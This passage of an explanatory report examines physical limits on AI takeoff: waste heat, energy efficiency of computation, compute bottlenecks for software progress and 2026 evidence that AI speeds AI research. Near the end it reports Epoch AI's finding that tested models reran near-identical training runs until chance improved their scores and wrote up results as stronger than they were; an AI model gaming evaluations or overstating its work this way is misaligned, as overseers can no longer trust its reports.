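*The Planetary Cost of AI Acceleration, Part II* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) gives the shortest deadline. The Earth currently absorbs about 1.36 watts per square metre more than it radiates. This energy imbalance adds up to 2.19 × 10²² joules a year. Zhu and Zhu estimate that another 1.42 × 10²³ joules would warm the planet by 0.3 °C and take it past 1.5 °C above preindustrial temperatures. At the current rate, that would take six and a half years, after which they expect an irreversible ecological collapse. They suggest that unrestrained growth of AI could cut the time to four or five years, and propose treating AI's heat as a new "planetary boundary", alongside nine existing environmental limits.

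Earth's energy imbalance is about 700 TW, and waste heat from all human energy use could account for at most 3% of it. Most of the rest is energy from sunlight that greenhouse gases keep from escaping as infrared radiation. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) statement *Earth’s climate swings increasingly out of balance* (2026) attributes the continuing warming to these gases. WMO's *State of the Climate* (2026) reports that the imbalance has grown by 0.30 watts per square metre per decade since 2001. At that rate, every 16 months it grows by as much as all human waste heat.

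Even 3% overstates the importance of waste heat, because the imbalance is only what remains after the Earth has warmed and begun to radiate more. Waste heat is about 1.5% of the full 2.7 watts per square metre that human greenhouse gases add. Murphy's figure of about a tenth of the imbalance is too high because Murphy divides the heat by the area of the Earth's shadow but the imbalance by the Earth's whole surface area, which is four times as large.

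Zhu and Zhu say that carbon emissions are the main cause of Earth's energy imbalance and that AI's heat is minor today. But their central equation sets the imbalance equal to human waste heat, plus heat from AI, minus whatever AI saves by making the economy more efficient. By that equation, the imbalance would now be about 20 TW instead of 700 TW. The equation also implies that more efficient shipping and management could bring the imbalance to zero, but eliminating all human waste heat would hardly change it.

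The figures for AI are smaller still:

| Source of heat | Power (TW) | Share of the energy imbalance |
|---|---|---|
| Earth's energy imbalance | 700 | 100% |
| All human energy use | 20 | 3% |
| All data centres, projected for 2030 | 0.11 | 0.016% |
| All data centres in 2025 | 0.055 | 0.008% |

The data-centre rows count only electricity. Including the fuel burned in power stations might double or triple the figures, but they would still be tiny. To shorten six and a half years to four or five, AI would have to release an average of 200–430 TW of heat over that period. That is 10 to 20 times all the energy people use now, and at least 3,700 times what data centres use. Data centres can affect the climate much more through the carbon dioxide from their power stations than through their heat.

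Six and a half years is not an absurd forecast for when warming will pass 1.5 °C, since the WMO puts warming in 2025 at about 1.43 °C. But a single year can be warmer than the long-term average, and crossing 1.5 °C would not by itself show that the global ecosystem was about to collapse.

Zhu and Zhu soon corrected much of this in *The Structural Case for the Eco-Civilization Paradigm* (2026), where they calculate that direct human heat is only 1/36 of the imbalance and that stopping all of it would not extend the timeline. They keep the countdown but now use it to argue for self-sufficient communities that could survive a changed climate.

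### Growth before the heat arrives

The most important range of energy use for an industrial explosion is below the table's first row. If energy use doubled four times, to 320 TW, waste heat would eventually warm the planet by about 0.2 °C. A country that reached that level first would have 16 times the energy that the whole world uses today. That would be more than enough for the decisive military lead that worries Forethought, and waste heat would not have slowed the country's growth.

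Faster growth would leave even less time for heat to slow it. With a doubling time of 16 days, energy use could go from 20 TW to 6 PW in a little over four months. Even if all of that energy were new heat, the total released during that growth would be about 1.2 × 10²² joules, which would warm the top 100 metres of the ocean by less than 0.1 °C. Most of the 3.5 °C of warming would come over the following years and decades, if the machines kept running. An economy growing at that speed could therefore overshoot a safe level of heat before the climate had responded, unless whoever controlled it had decided in advance where to stop.

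## How much computation energy can buy

Heat and sunlight limit how much energy computers on Earth could use, and how much they could compute with that energy depends on how many operations they perform per joule. For machines that erase information, thermodynamics sets a maximum of about 3 × 10¹⁹ simple operations per joule, roughly four million times what the best AI hardware of 2026 achieves. Today's type of chip will probably stop improving after its efficiency rises about another hundredfold. Neither limit applies to how much an AI system can accomplish with each operation, and improvements in this account for about half of the estimated room for growth on Earth.

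### The least energy needed to erase a bit

A memory cell that is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before, which leaves one possible state and no entropy. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain Q/T when they absorb heat Q at temperature T, so the heat released is at least

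Q = kT ln 2.

The Landauer limit is the minimum energy needed to erase one bit. At 300 K it is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

Cooling a computer on Earth doesn't lower the minimum total energy needed per erasure. At 3 K, each erasure could release a hundredth as much heat as at 300 K, but even a perfect refrigerator would need 99 times that much energy to move the heat into surroundings at 300 K, so the total would be the same. Computers in deep space could use less energy per erasure because they could radiate heat at a lower temperature, though they would need much larger radiators.

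To convert erasures into operations, Davidson and colleagues consider an operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one. It loses 8 bits, and they allow about two more for intermediate steps. At ten erasures per operation, the limit is about 3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule. Ordinary circuits erase far more than ten bits per operation. A simple 8-bit multiplier contains 64 AND gates, and each discards information because an output of 0 could have come from three different pairs of inputs.

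According to NVIDIA, the leading maker of AI chips, a 100-megawatt data centre with 40,000 of its Rubin processors can do 7 × 10²⁰ 8-bit operations per second. That is 7 × 10¹² operations per joule, about four million times below the limit.

### Why ordinary chips stop short

Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) estimated in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* that CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present computers, can perform at most about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule on 4-bit numbers. After adjusting for precision, that is about 200 times the energy efficiency of NVIDIA's H100, then a leading AI chip. The estimate is uncertain by roughly a factor of five either way, and they gave a 50% chance that progress would stop before reaching the 200-fold gain.

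Part of the gap between this figure and the Landauer limit comes from thermal noise. A bit held by an energy barrier E flips by accident with a probability of about e^(−E/kT). If the barrier equals the Landauer limit, the probability is one half and the bit is useless. Reducing the probability to around 10⁻¹⁷ takes a barrier of 1 electronvolt (eV), or 56 times the Landauer limit. Present chips lose that energy as heat every time they switch.

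Chips also switch many transistors per operation. Ho and colleagues assume between 30 and 3,000 for an ideal 4-bit design. The H100 has about 148,000 transistors for each 16-bit operation it completes per clock cycle, although a bare 16-bit multiplier might need only about 4,800. Many of the remaining transistors handle control or other number formats.

Wires probably use more energy than the transistors they connect. Charging and discharging a wire releases CV² of heat, where C is its capacitance and V the voltage. According to Ho and colleagues' figures, today's chips charge about 240 nanometres of wire for each transistor they switch. At 0.7 volts, this releases about 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Shorter wires would reduce this heat, but capacitance per centimetre has hardly changed in 10 to 20 years.

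Halving the voltage would cut the switching energy by three-quarters. In theory, transistors can work at 0.036 volts, but they switch more slowly at low voltages, so more current leaks during each operation. In some circuits, lowering the voltage below about 0.2 volts therefore raises the energy per operation.

Fetching data from memory takes more energy than computing with it. Reading one bit from a separate memory chip uses about 5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), while a whole 16-bit operation uses about 0.15, so fetching one 16-bit number takes as much energy as about 500 operations. NVIDIA's Rubin processors have to do about 1,800 operations on 4-bit numbers for every byte they fetch, or their arithmetic units sit idle. Ho and colleagues' estimate mostly covers wires inside the arithmetic units, so it is optimistic for programs that constantly fetch new data.

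| Hardware | Precision | Operations per joule |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's 2026 data centre | 16-bit | 1.6 × 10¹² |
| NVIDIA's 2026 data centre | 8-bit | 7 × 10¹² |
| NVIDIA's 2026 data centre | 4-bit | 1.4 × 10¹³ |
| Best chips of the present kind (Ho and colleagues) | 8-bit | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ |
| Ten switches per operation, each losing 1 eV | 8-bit | 6 × 10¹⁷ |
| Landauer limit, ten erasures per operation | 8-bit | 3 × 10¹⁹ |

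The table suggests that present technology could still become 170 to 340 times more energy-efficient, depending on precision. But NVIDIA's figures cover the power used by the whole site. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that the main processors use only about 40% of the power in AI data centres, so the chips themselves may have room to improve by a factor of 70 to 130. That would take 12 to 15 years at the 40% annual improvement reported in Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

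Ho and colleagues calculate that even under this modest limit, a year of the world's energy supply could power about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations on the best possible chips, ten billion times as many as it took to train GPT-4.

### Computing without erasing

Reversible computing avoids the Landauer limit by erasing almost no information. A reversible gate gives a different output for every input. One such gate takes two bits and flips the second if the first is 1. Applying it again restores the original bits, so the gate loses no information and has no minimum energy requirement.

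A computer built from reversible gates would fill its memory with intermediate results. To clear them without erasing anything, it could copy out the answer and then run the calculation backwards. This roughly doubles the number of steps and takes extra memory. The computer would still have to erase the answers eventually, but a long calculation can have a short answer, so there may be little to erase.

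Saving energy this way also means running slowly. When a circuit suddenly charges a wire of capacitance C to a voltage V, it loses ½CV² as heat, however low the wire's resistance R. If it raises the voltage gradually over a time t much longer than RC, it loses only about CV² × RC/t. Running ten times slower therefore cuts the heat per operation tenfold, until leakage causes most of the loss. But doing the same amount of work per second then takes ten times as many chips.

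Using more chips at slower speeds to save energy would currently cost far more than it saves. By Ho and colleagues' figures, an H100 cost $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 of electricity in five years. Replacing it with ten slower chips at $30,000 each would cost an extra $270,000 and save $2,700 of electricity. The trade might be worthwhile in an automated economy with very cheap chips and scarce energy.

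Some physicists doubt that reversible computing would save energy at all. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Professor David Wolpert* (2020), Wolpert says that statistical physicists now regard it as a non-starter, and that much of the original work predates the modern physics needed to analyse it properly. Nobody has yet shown that a useful machine could beat the Landauer limit this way.

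### Room for growth in chips and energy

Davidson and colleagues estimated how much effective compute could grow in total from better software, better chips and more energy. In the current version of their note, they estimate that software could contribute about 12 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), one fewer than in an earlier version.

| Source of growth | Davidson and colleagues' estimate | With the figures below |
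|---|---|---|
| Better software | 12 (range 9–15) | Unknown |
| Better chips of the present kind | 2 | About 2 |
| Better chips up to the Landauer limit, including those 2 | 6 | 5 to 6.6 |
| More energy on Earth | 5 | 4.5 to 5 |
| Further energy from the whole Sun | 9 | 11 |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth, or 76 doublings, and 32 with the Sun's entire output, or 106 doublings.

How much chips can improve depends on how much of the energy in each switch they recover. If every operation takes ten switches that each lose 1 eV, chips can improve about 90,000-fold, or 5 orders of magnitude. Reaching the full 6.6 orders of magnitude would require recovering most of the energy that keeps bits stable, using much the same techniques as reversible computing.

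Davidson and colleagues assumed that AI used 0.1–0.3% of the world's electricity and could raise its share a hundredfold, to 10–30%. They then multiplied by 3,000 for the growth of solar power on Earth. Our World in Data's *How much energy do data centers and artificial intelligence use?* (2026) estimates that AI-focused data centres had already reached 0.49% of the world's electricity use in 2025, or 155 terawatt-hours, so getting to 10–30% would now take a 20- to 60-fold increase.

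A more direct check starts from the average power those data centres used, about 18 gigawatts. If AI took 10–30% of the 6 PW that Binder's panels could supply from all the Earth's land, it would have 34,000 to 100,000 times as much power as in 2025. This is three to nine times less than Davidson and colleagues calculated, but they had rounded their figure down, so their estimate of 5 orders of magnitude is still nearly right. Going from 6 PW to the Sun's whole output adds nearly 11 more orders of magnitude, rather than 9.

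Gravity sets a far higher limit than energy does. In *Black Holes and the Intelligence Explosion*, the physicist and AI researcher Dan Roberts calculates that roughly 10³⁷ AI processors packed together, with a mass on the order of 100 million Suns, would collapse into a black hole. At the power each processor uses today, the Sun could power only about 3 × 10²³ of them, so a civilisation would run out of energy long before it reached the gravitational limit. Roberts thinks the limit matters only to people who imagine AI as an infinitely powerful god.

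### The estimate for software

The software figure is much less well supported. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate that a human brain does about 10²⁴ operations in a lifetime of learning. They assume that GPT-6, which did not exist when they wrote, would need 10²⁹ operations to train, and that each of its operations would be about as useful as one of the brain's. These assumptions make its training 100,000 times less efficient than human learning, which gives the first 5 orders of magnitude.

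They add another 4 to 10 because human learning is inefficient. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and much of their learning material is poor. The human brain also evolved by blind trial and error and had to be able to grow in a body. These are good reasons to expect some room for improvement, but they don't determine whether it is tenfold or a billionfold.

Even the first 5 orders of magnitude are uncertain. In *New report on how much computational power it takes to match the human brain*, Carlsmith compared four ways to estimate the brain's computing power and warned that all of them are limited by severe gaps in what scientists know about how brains process information. If the brain does a hundred times more operations than Davidson and colleagues assume, the 5 becomes 3, and if it does a hundred times fewer, the 5 becomes 7. The result is just as sensitive to the training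 figure. If an AI system matched people after 10²⁷ operations, its software would have two fewer orders of magnitude to gain.

Taken literally, a gain of 12 orders of magnitude would cut the training of such a model from 10²⁹ operations to 10¹⁷, which a single Rubin processor could do in six seconds. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment. With 10¹⁷ operations, a model with a billion parameters could be trained on about 17 million words and fragments, roughly the length of a hundred novels. No known law rules out a machine that learns everything a person knows from that much text, but there is no evidence that one could. Better methods might also help large models much more than small ones, in which case this test would be too strict.

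So 12 is a guess about undiscovered algorithms. It could be too high or too low, and therefore can't serve as a ceiling.

### Whether brains are already near the limit

Yudkowsky has argued that the brain is about half a million times less energy-efficient than thermodynamics allows, because nerve cells must pump thousands of ions across their membranes after each signal. On this view, engineers or AI systems could build far more efficient minds.

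The programmer Jacob Cannell disagrees, arguing in *Brain Efficiency* that the brain is within about a factor of ten of the energy limit for a machine of its size. If AI matched the brain only when chips were also close to their limits, hardware could improve little after that, and AI takeoff would be slower.

Cannell allows up to 1 eV for every nanometre a signal travels along a wire. Sending the brain's signals reliably would then take about 1 watt, compared with the 10 watts or so that the brain uses. Cannell also treats each synapse, a connection between nerve cells, as an analogue multiplier. An analogue signal needs about 100,000 charged particles to rise above the noise with 8-bit precision. Across the whole brain, these multiplications add 0.1 to 1 watt.

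*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation* (2023), a reply by the pseudonymous DaemonicSigil, rejects each step. A machine can recover most of the energy that keeps a bit stable, so only the amount set by the Landauer limit has to become heat. Moving a bit has no minimum energy, since a hard drive can drift through space without using any. Multiplication also doesn't have to be analogue. An 8-bit multiplication takes about 6,000 eV by Cannell's method, but the thermodynamic minimum for a digital one is less than 0.32 eV.

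Cannell replied that all conventional computers lose this energy, and agreed that the claim should refer to "limits for conventional computation". This narrower claim holds up fairly well, since Ho and colleagues' estimate for the best possible chips works out to about 5,300 eV per 8-bit operation, close to Cannell's 6,000.

The brain's overall efficiency is harder to estimate. Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023) estimates that a brain does 10²³ to 10²⁵ operations in 30 years, which at 10 watts is 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ per joule. That is at most 100 times below Ho and colleagues' limit but 30,000 to 3 million times below the Landauer limit. Yudkowsky's figure of half a million falls within the second range, so he and Cannell could both be right about different limits. In Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel* (2020), Riedel, a physicist, also considers it very unlikely that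 the brain computes anywhere near the Landauer limit.

Cannell's conclusion about AI takeoff is weaker than the physics behind it. Readers of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* pointed out that an AI system could use a computer the size of a factory. A 1-gigawatt power station supplies as much power as 100 million brains use. According to one reader's summary, Cannell agreed that energy would not tightly constrain early human-level AI, but expected energy to become a larger share of the cost.

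Efficient hardware can also be fast. By Cannell's own figures, a machine as efficient as the brain but a thousand times faster would need about 10 kilowatts and give off heat about as intensely as current AI chips. It could do a year's thinking in nine hours. A machine a million times faster would need 10 megawatts. If it were the size of a brain, it would be hotter than the Sun's surface, and if it were larger, signals would take longer to cross it.

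For software, Cannell argues that brains already learn efficiently, which the success of large neural networks seems to support, but calls this argument "softer and less quantitative". It conflicts with Davidson and colleagues' estimate of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude of possible improvement beyond the brain, and calculations about heat can't settle which is right.

### Fewer operations for the same task

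Energy per task can fall much faster than energy per operation. The IEA reports that the energy AI uses for a given task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. Hardware efficiency improved by only about 40% a year, so other changes must have contributed at least a sevenfold gain a year. Much of this came from software that needs fewer operations for the same result, though lower-precision arithmetic and keeping chips busier can also help.

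New uses of AI offset some of the savings. Our World in Data reports that a typical text query to Google's Gemini used 0.24 watt-hours in 2025, while the processors running an AI agent that reasons through a task use around 50 watt-hours per request. A human brain uses that much in about five hours, and a whole person in half an hour. An agent that finished a day's work in one such request would use less energy than a person doing the same work, even if the rest of the data centre tripled the total. This is true even though the person's brain might do up to 150 times more operations per joule.

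## Power, chips and experiments as limits on AI takeoff

A common argument for a slow AI takeoff is that more capable AI needs more computation, and therefore more chips and electricity, but chip factories and power stations take years to build. This is an argument against any takeoff that depends on much more hardware. It doesn't rule out rapid progress on existing chips, because better software can get more out of them. The main uncertainty is whether researchers, human or artificial, can find that software without far more computing power for experiments.

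### Three feedback loops

AI could speed up its own progress by improving its software, designing better chips, or using robots to build more chip factories. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares the delays in these three feedback loops and the chance that each would keep accelerating.

| Loop | Main delay today | Physical limits that affect it | Chance of continued acceleration |
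|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a new model | Computing power for experiments, communication between chips | 50% |
| Chip design | Many months to adapt factories and make the new chips | Energy lost in each operation | 65% |
| Chip production | Years to build a factory | Power supply, materials, waste heat | 80% |

The last column gives Forethought's rough odds that each loop would keep speeding up by itself once AI did all the work in it. These odds don't account for regulation, war or other human obstacles.

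A feedback loop keeps speeding up if doubling its inputs more than doubles its output. Chip production is the most likely to keep speeding up, because twice as many robots can build about twice as many factories, and any improvement in the robots adds to that. For software, Forethought cites an estimate of 1.2 doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research labour. The range is 0.4 to 3.6, so the software loop could easily slow down instead.

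Chip production is the loop most likely to get going, but delays make it the slowest to do so. Suppose that a loop's existing capacity could create ten times as much new capacity every year. By the lag equation for factories, capacity would double about every two months with a three-month delay, but only every seven and a half months with a two-year delay. Robot builders could shorten the longer delay, but the robots would have to be made first.

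Forethought expects AI to take over software research first, because that work happens entirely on computers and AI companies can record their own staff doing it. Chip engineering depends more on knowledge that specialists pass on in person, and chip production needs capable robots.

### How fast the hardware is growing

The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to Epoch AI. That is growth of about 2.5 times a year, down from roughly six times in 2023. Epoch AI also found that the record for computing capacity at a single data centre has grown faster, doubling every seven months since August 2024. In September 2026, Epoch AI put the power of the largest operating site, Colossus 2 in Tennessee, at about 946 megawatts.

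If the computing power of the largest AI site keeps doubling every seven months and chips keep becoming 40% more efficient each year, the largest site will need about 2.3 times as much power each year. In about three and a half years it would use 18 gigawatts, which equals the average power use of all the world's AI data centres in 2025. That would be hard to supply at one site, but it is only around a thousandth of world energy use.

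More immediate obstacles include the shortages of grid connections, gas turbines and memory chips that the IEA reports. An AI processor needs memory and a packaging plant to join the two, so a shortage at any stage holds up the others. Money could also run short. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed their operating cash flow in the third quarter of 2026.

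The total computing power of the chips a supplier ships can still jump when it switches to a better design. Epoch AI reports that Broadcom, which makes Google's AI chips, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, and that their total computing power doubled because the newer chips were more powerful. This is one quarter from one supplier, so it doesn't establish a trend.

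### Getting more from the same chips

Software has improved about as fast as the chip supply has grown. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation needed to train a model to the standard of GPT-2, an early language model, fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.6-fold a year. Other estimates it cites range from threefold to tenfold a year, depending on which parts of the process they cover.

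Software improved while companies were buying more chips, and some of the gains may depend on having those extra chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that training methods improved efficiency by 1.5 times a year for small models and 2.5 times for the largest ones. A company with a fixed stock of chips could not keep training larger models, so it might miss some of these gains.

Progress could also stall because AI improves some parts of the software much more than others. If half of a program's computation goes to a part that AI can't improve, perfecting everything else only doubles the program's efficiency. Similarly, code that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect growth spurts, in which progress accelerates until it reaches a part that AI can't speed up.

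Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* simulates what happens after AI takes over software research, with the stock of chips held constant. It finds that one year could easily bring more than three years of AI progress at the recent pace, and perhaps more than ten, but not thirty without a major change in how AI works. Software supplied only about half of past progress, so getting three years of total progress from software alone requires six years' worth of software progress. Forethought warns against trusting the exact numbers, which depend heavily on how well research labour can make up for a shortage of experiments.

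### Why experiments need chips

Researchers often can't tell whether an idea works until they have trained a model with it. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development computing for the final training of models, and the rest for experiments and other training that never directly reached a product. AI systems doing research would also need chips to run. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

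Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe the problem with a standard economic formula. Research effort F depends on research computing K and labour L:

F = [γK^ρ + (1 − γ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here γ is the weight on computing, and σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how well one input can replace the other. If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If σ is below 1, a fixed supply of chips limits research effort, however much labour is added. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes F = K^γ L^(1−γ).

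Software efficiency A then improves at the rate

dA/dt = θA^φ F^λ.

The constant θ sets the pace, φ measures whether earlier progress makes new ideas easier or harder to find, and λ accounts for researchers duplicating each other's work. Whitfill and Wu show that explosive growth requires φ above 1 if σ is below 1 and the stock of chips is fixed. With φ above 1, even a constant number of human researchers would eventually produce explosive growth, which they consider fairly implausible.

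Suppose that AI suddenly raises research labour 1,000-fold while the stock of chips stays the same. Labour and computing have equal weight, and software would otherwise have improved threefold a year as both inputs tripled. For simplicity, φ is 0 and λ is 1, so in the long run each doubling of effort doubles software efficiency. Better software also lets the same chips run more AI researchers.

| σ | Rise in research effort at the start | Most that unlimited labour could add | Software gain after 1 year | After 2 years |
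|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.58 (strong substitution) | 330 times | No maximum | Doubles in less than a day | – |
| 1 | 32 times | No maximum | 340 times | 1,300 times |
| 0.8 | 8 times | 16 times | 12 times | 25 times |
| 0.5 (weak substitution) | 2 times | 2 times | 3.2 times | 5.4 times |
| *Normal progress, with growing inputs* | – | – | *3 times* | *9 times* |

If labour substitutes easily for chips, software would improve so quickly that training time would become the limit. If it substitutes poorly, a thousand times as much labour would hardly help in the first year, and by the second year progress would be behind the normal trend, because that trend includes a growing supply of chips.

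The row for 0.8 shows that a computing bottleneck doesn't always mean slow progress. Software would gain more in the first year than it normally does in two, then slow down. That burst could matter if AI were already close to a dangerous capability.

### Why the estimates conflict

Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies used much more of it per employee. If the companies readily replaced labour with computing as prices changed, the two are good substitutes. This version of the estimate gives a σ of 2.58.

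But the companies may have bought more computing because their models were getting bigger. A method that works in a small model can fail in a large one, so researchers may need to experiment on models close to the size of the best current ones. Models grew so fast that each such experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though computing became cheaper. When Whitfill and Wu count experiments instead of raw computing, they estimate σ at −0.10. σ can't be negative in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would be useless without extra experiments.

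The truth could lie anywhere between these estimates. Careful researchers can choose better experiments and learn more from small ones, which favours a higher σ. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI's argument for a lower σ, that inputs in other parts of the economy are often poor substitutes for each other. Epoch AI knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research.

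Whitfill and Wu can't settle the matter with their data. They have 27 yearly observations from four companies, and they assume that research always used a third as much computing as training. That assumption fixes the number of large experiments a company could run, but the second version of the calculation is supposed to measure the effect of that number. The later estimate for OpenAI implies that research used nine times as much computing as final training. A different ratio wouldn't matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody has shown that it did.

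The high estimate is also sensitive to the choice of data and method. Using only data from 2020 onwards lowers it from 2.58 to 1.49, and calculating computing prices differently lowers it to 0.89. In Whitfill and Wu's model, a value below 1 would prevent an explosion, although they describe the results of such checks as qualitatively similar.

Later research has mostly assumed a value for σ instead of measuring it. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the earlier findings inconclusive. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes that software progress depends only on compute for experiments, partly to simplify the model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI replacing human researchers and leaves experiments for later work.

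The software loop can fail to accelerate even when σ is 1 and labour has no fixed maximum effect. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* gives computing two-thirds of the weight. Doubling labour alone then counts as only a third of a doubling in research effort, and the return on that labour falls below the level needed for continued acceleration.

AI companies could test this directly by randomly assigning research teams different amounts of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper method: asking managers how much faster their teams would progress with twice the researchers, twice the computing power or both.

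### How quickly a model can train

Training a large model takes time even with unlimited chips, because part of the work has to happen in sequence. The model processes a batch of text, adjusts its parameters and only then starts on the next batch. For each batch, data must pass forwards through all the model's layers and then back again, with chips exchanging results along the way. The minimum training time is therefore about

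t = (D/B) × 2nmτ,

where D is the amount of training text, B the amount in each batch, n the number of layers, m the number of exchanges per layer in each direction and τ the delay per exchange.

Suppose a model with 100 layers trains on 100 trillion words and word fragments, in batches of 10 million. If chips exchange data twice per layer in each direction, and each exchange takes 10 microseconds, each batch takes at least 4 milliseconds. The model needs 10 million batches, so training takes at least 11 hours. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, but today's training runs, which last months, appear to be far from this limit.

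Larger models would be closer to the limit on how far adding chips can shorten training. A model with 100 times as many parameters, trained on 100 times as much text, would need 10,000 times as much computation. If it kept the same proportions, it would have about 4.6 times as many layers. With the same batch size, training would take at least seven months, regardless of the number of chips. Larger batches would shorten this, but beyond some size the model learns little from the extra text in each batch.

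The speed of light accounts for only part of this limit. A signal crosses 200 metres of optical fibre in about 1 microsecond, so most of a 10-microsecond delay inside a building comes from electronics and software that engineers could improve.

Distance matters more when a company spreads training across several sites to find enough power. A signal takes about 5 milliseconds to travel 1,000 km through fibre. If two sites that far apart had to exchange data at every layer, the first model would take nearly eight months to train. If each site held a full copy of the model and the sites exchanged results once per batch, the delay would add only about 28 hours, provided the connection could carry enough data. A power shortage at one site therefore doesn't have to limit the size of a training run.

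Communication delays limit how soon one generation of models can follow another, but not how much better each generation is. They also matter much less for small experiments and for adjustments to already trained models. Forethought thinks researchers could test some of these adjustments within a day. It suggests effective compute might double about once a day at most, roughly 100 times faster than in recent years, but presents this as a theoretical possibility, not a forecast.

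### Evidence from AI companies in 2026

The best evidence that AI is already speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR is a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, and Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave it access to internal data. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025.

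The size of the acceleration is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, and is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

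Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling the overall pace of AI progress would require a much larger increase in research labour. Progress comes from both better software and more computing for training. If only software speeds up, it has to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the overall pace. If labour and experiments matter equally and computing for experiments doesn't speed up, labour must rise by the square of that factor, or roughly six to nine times. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so Cotra guesses that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic staff informally report about a twelvefold gain.

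Other evidence suggests a smaller gain. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculates that this makes researchers more than twice as productive if the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

If computing for experiments had merely followed its old trend, the doubling would be evidence against labour being a very weak substitute for computing. With an elasticity of substitution (σ) of 0.5 and equal weights on the two inputs, no amount of extra labour could make software improve more than twice as fast, and Cotra's calculation requires it to improve 2.5 to 3 times as fast.

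Anthropic may have increased its computing for experiments as well. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that more productive researchers would have given it a strong incentive to do so. In Tadepalli's model, the speed of software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × computing^0.45, so tripling it takes 7.4 times as much labour if computing is fixed, but only three times as much if computing also triples. Tadepalli concludes that AI's share of the acceleration is below 50%. That conclusion is plausible, but it rests more on an argument about incentives than on published figures for Anthropic's computing.

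Epoch AI's tests of AI working alone gave much weaker results. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each try to invent a new training method with 3,000 hours of chip time. They compared the results with a recent method by human researchers that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 35% of the human method's improvement on a generous assessment, but only 15% after an adjustment for how slowly its method ran. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

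Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look stronger than they were. Newer models that had probably seen the human method in their training data still didn't match it. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports a broader test, in which the best models scored 65% on tasks from Epoch AI's own work.

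METR's and Epoch AI's findings are compatible. METR studied a company where people choose the problems and check the work, and much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. AI can greatly speed up such a company by writing code and running experiments, even if it rarely produces a good new idea. Epoch AI tested whether AI could do a whole research project without that human help, though only on one problem and with models that newer ones have surpassed. Until AI can do this, human judgement remains a bottleneck that more chips wouldn't remove.

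Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the software loop would have to be to accelerate without more people or chips. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. Raising a model's score by one point takes roughly 15% more software efficiency. If research effort and software efficiency grow in proportion, each point must therefore make research about 15% more productive to sustain the acceleration. They roughly estimate that each point actually makes research 9% more productive.

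That estimate came before METR's report, and Cunningham and colleagues say the gain has been rising. Two of them write in a short summary from METR (2026) that the calibration is very loose and that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that METR also saw no bottleneck at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis behind this finding.

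### What limited power does and doesn't prevent

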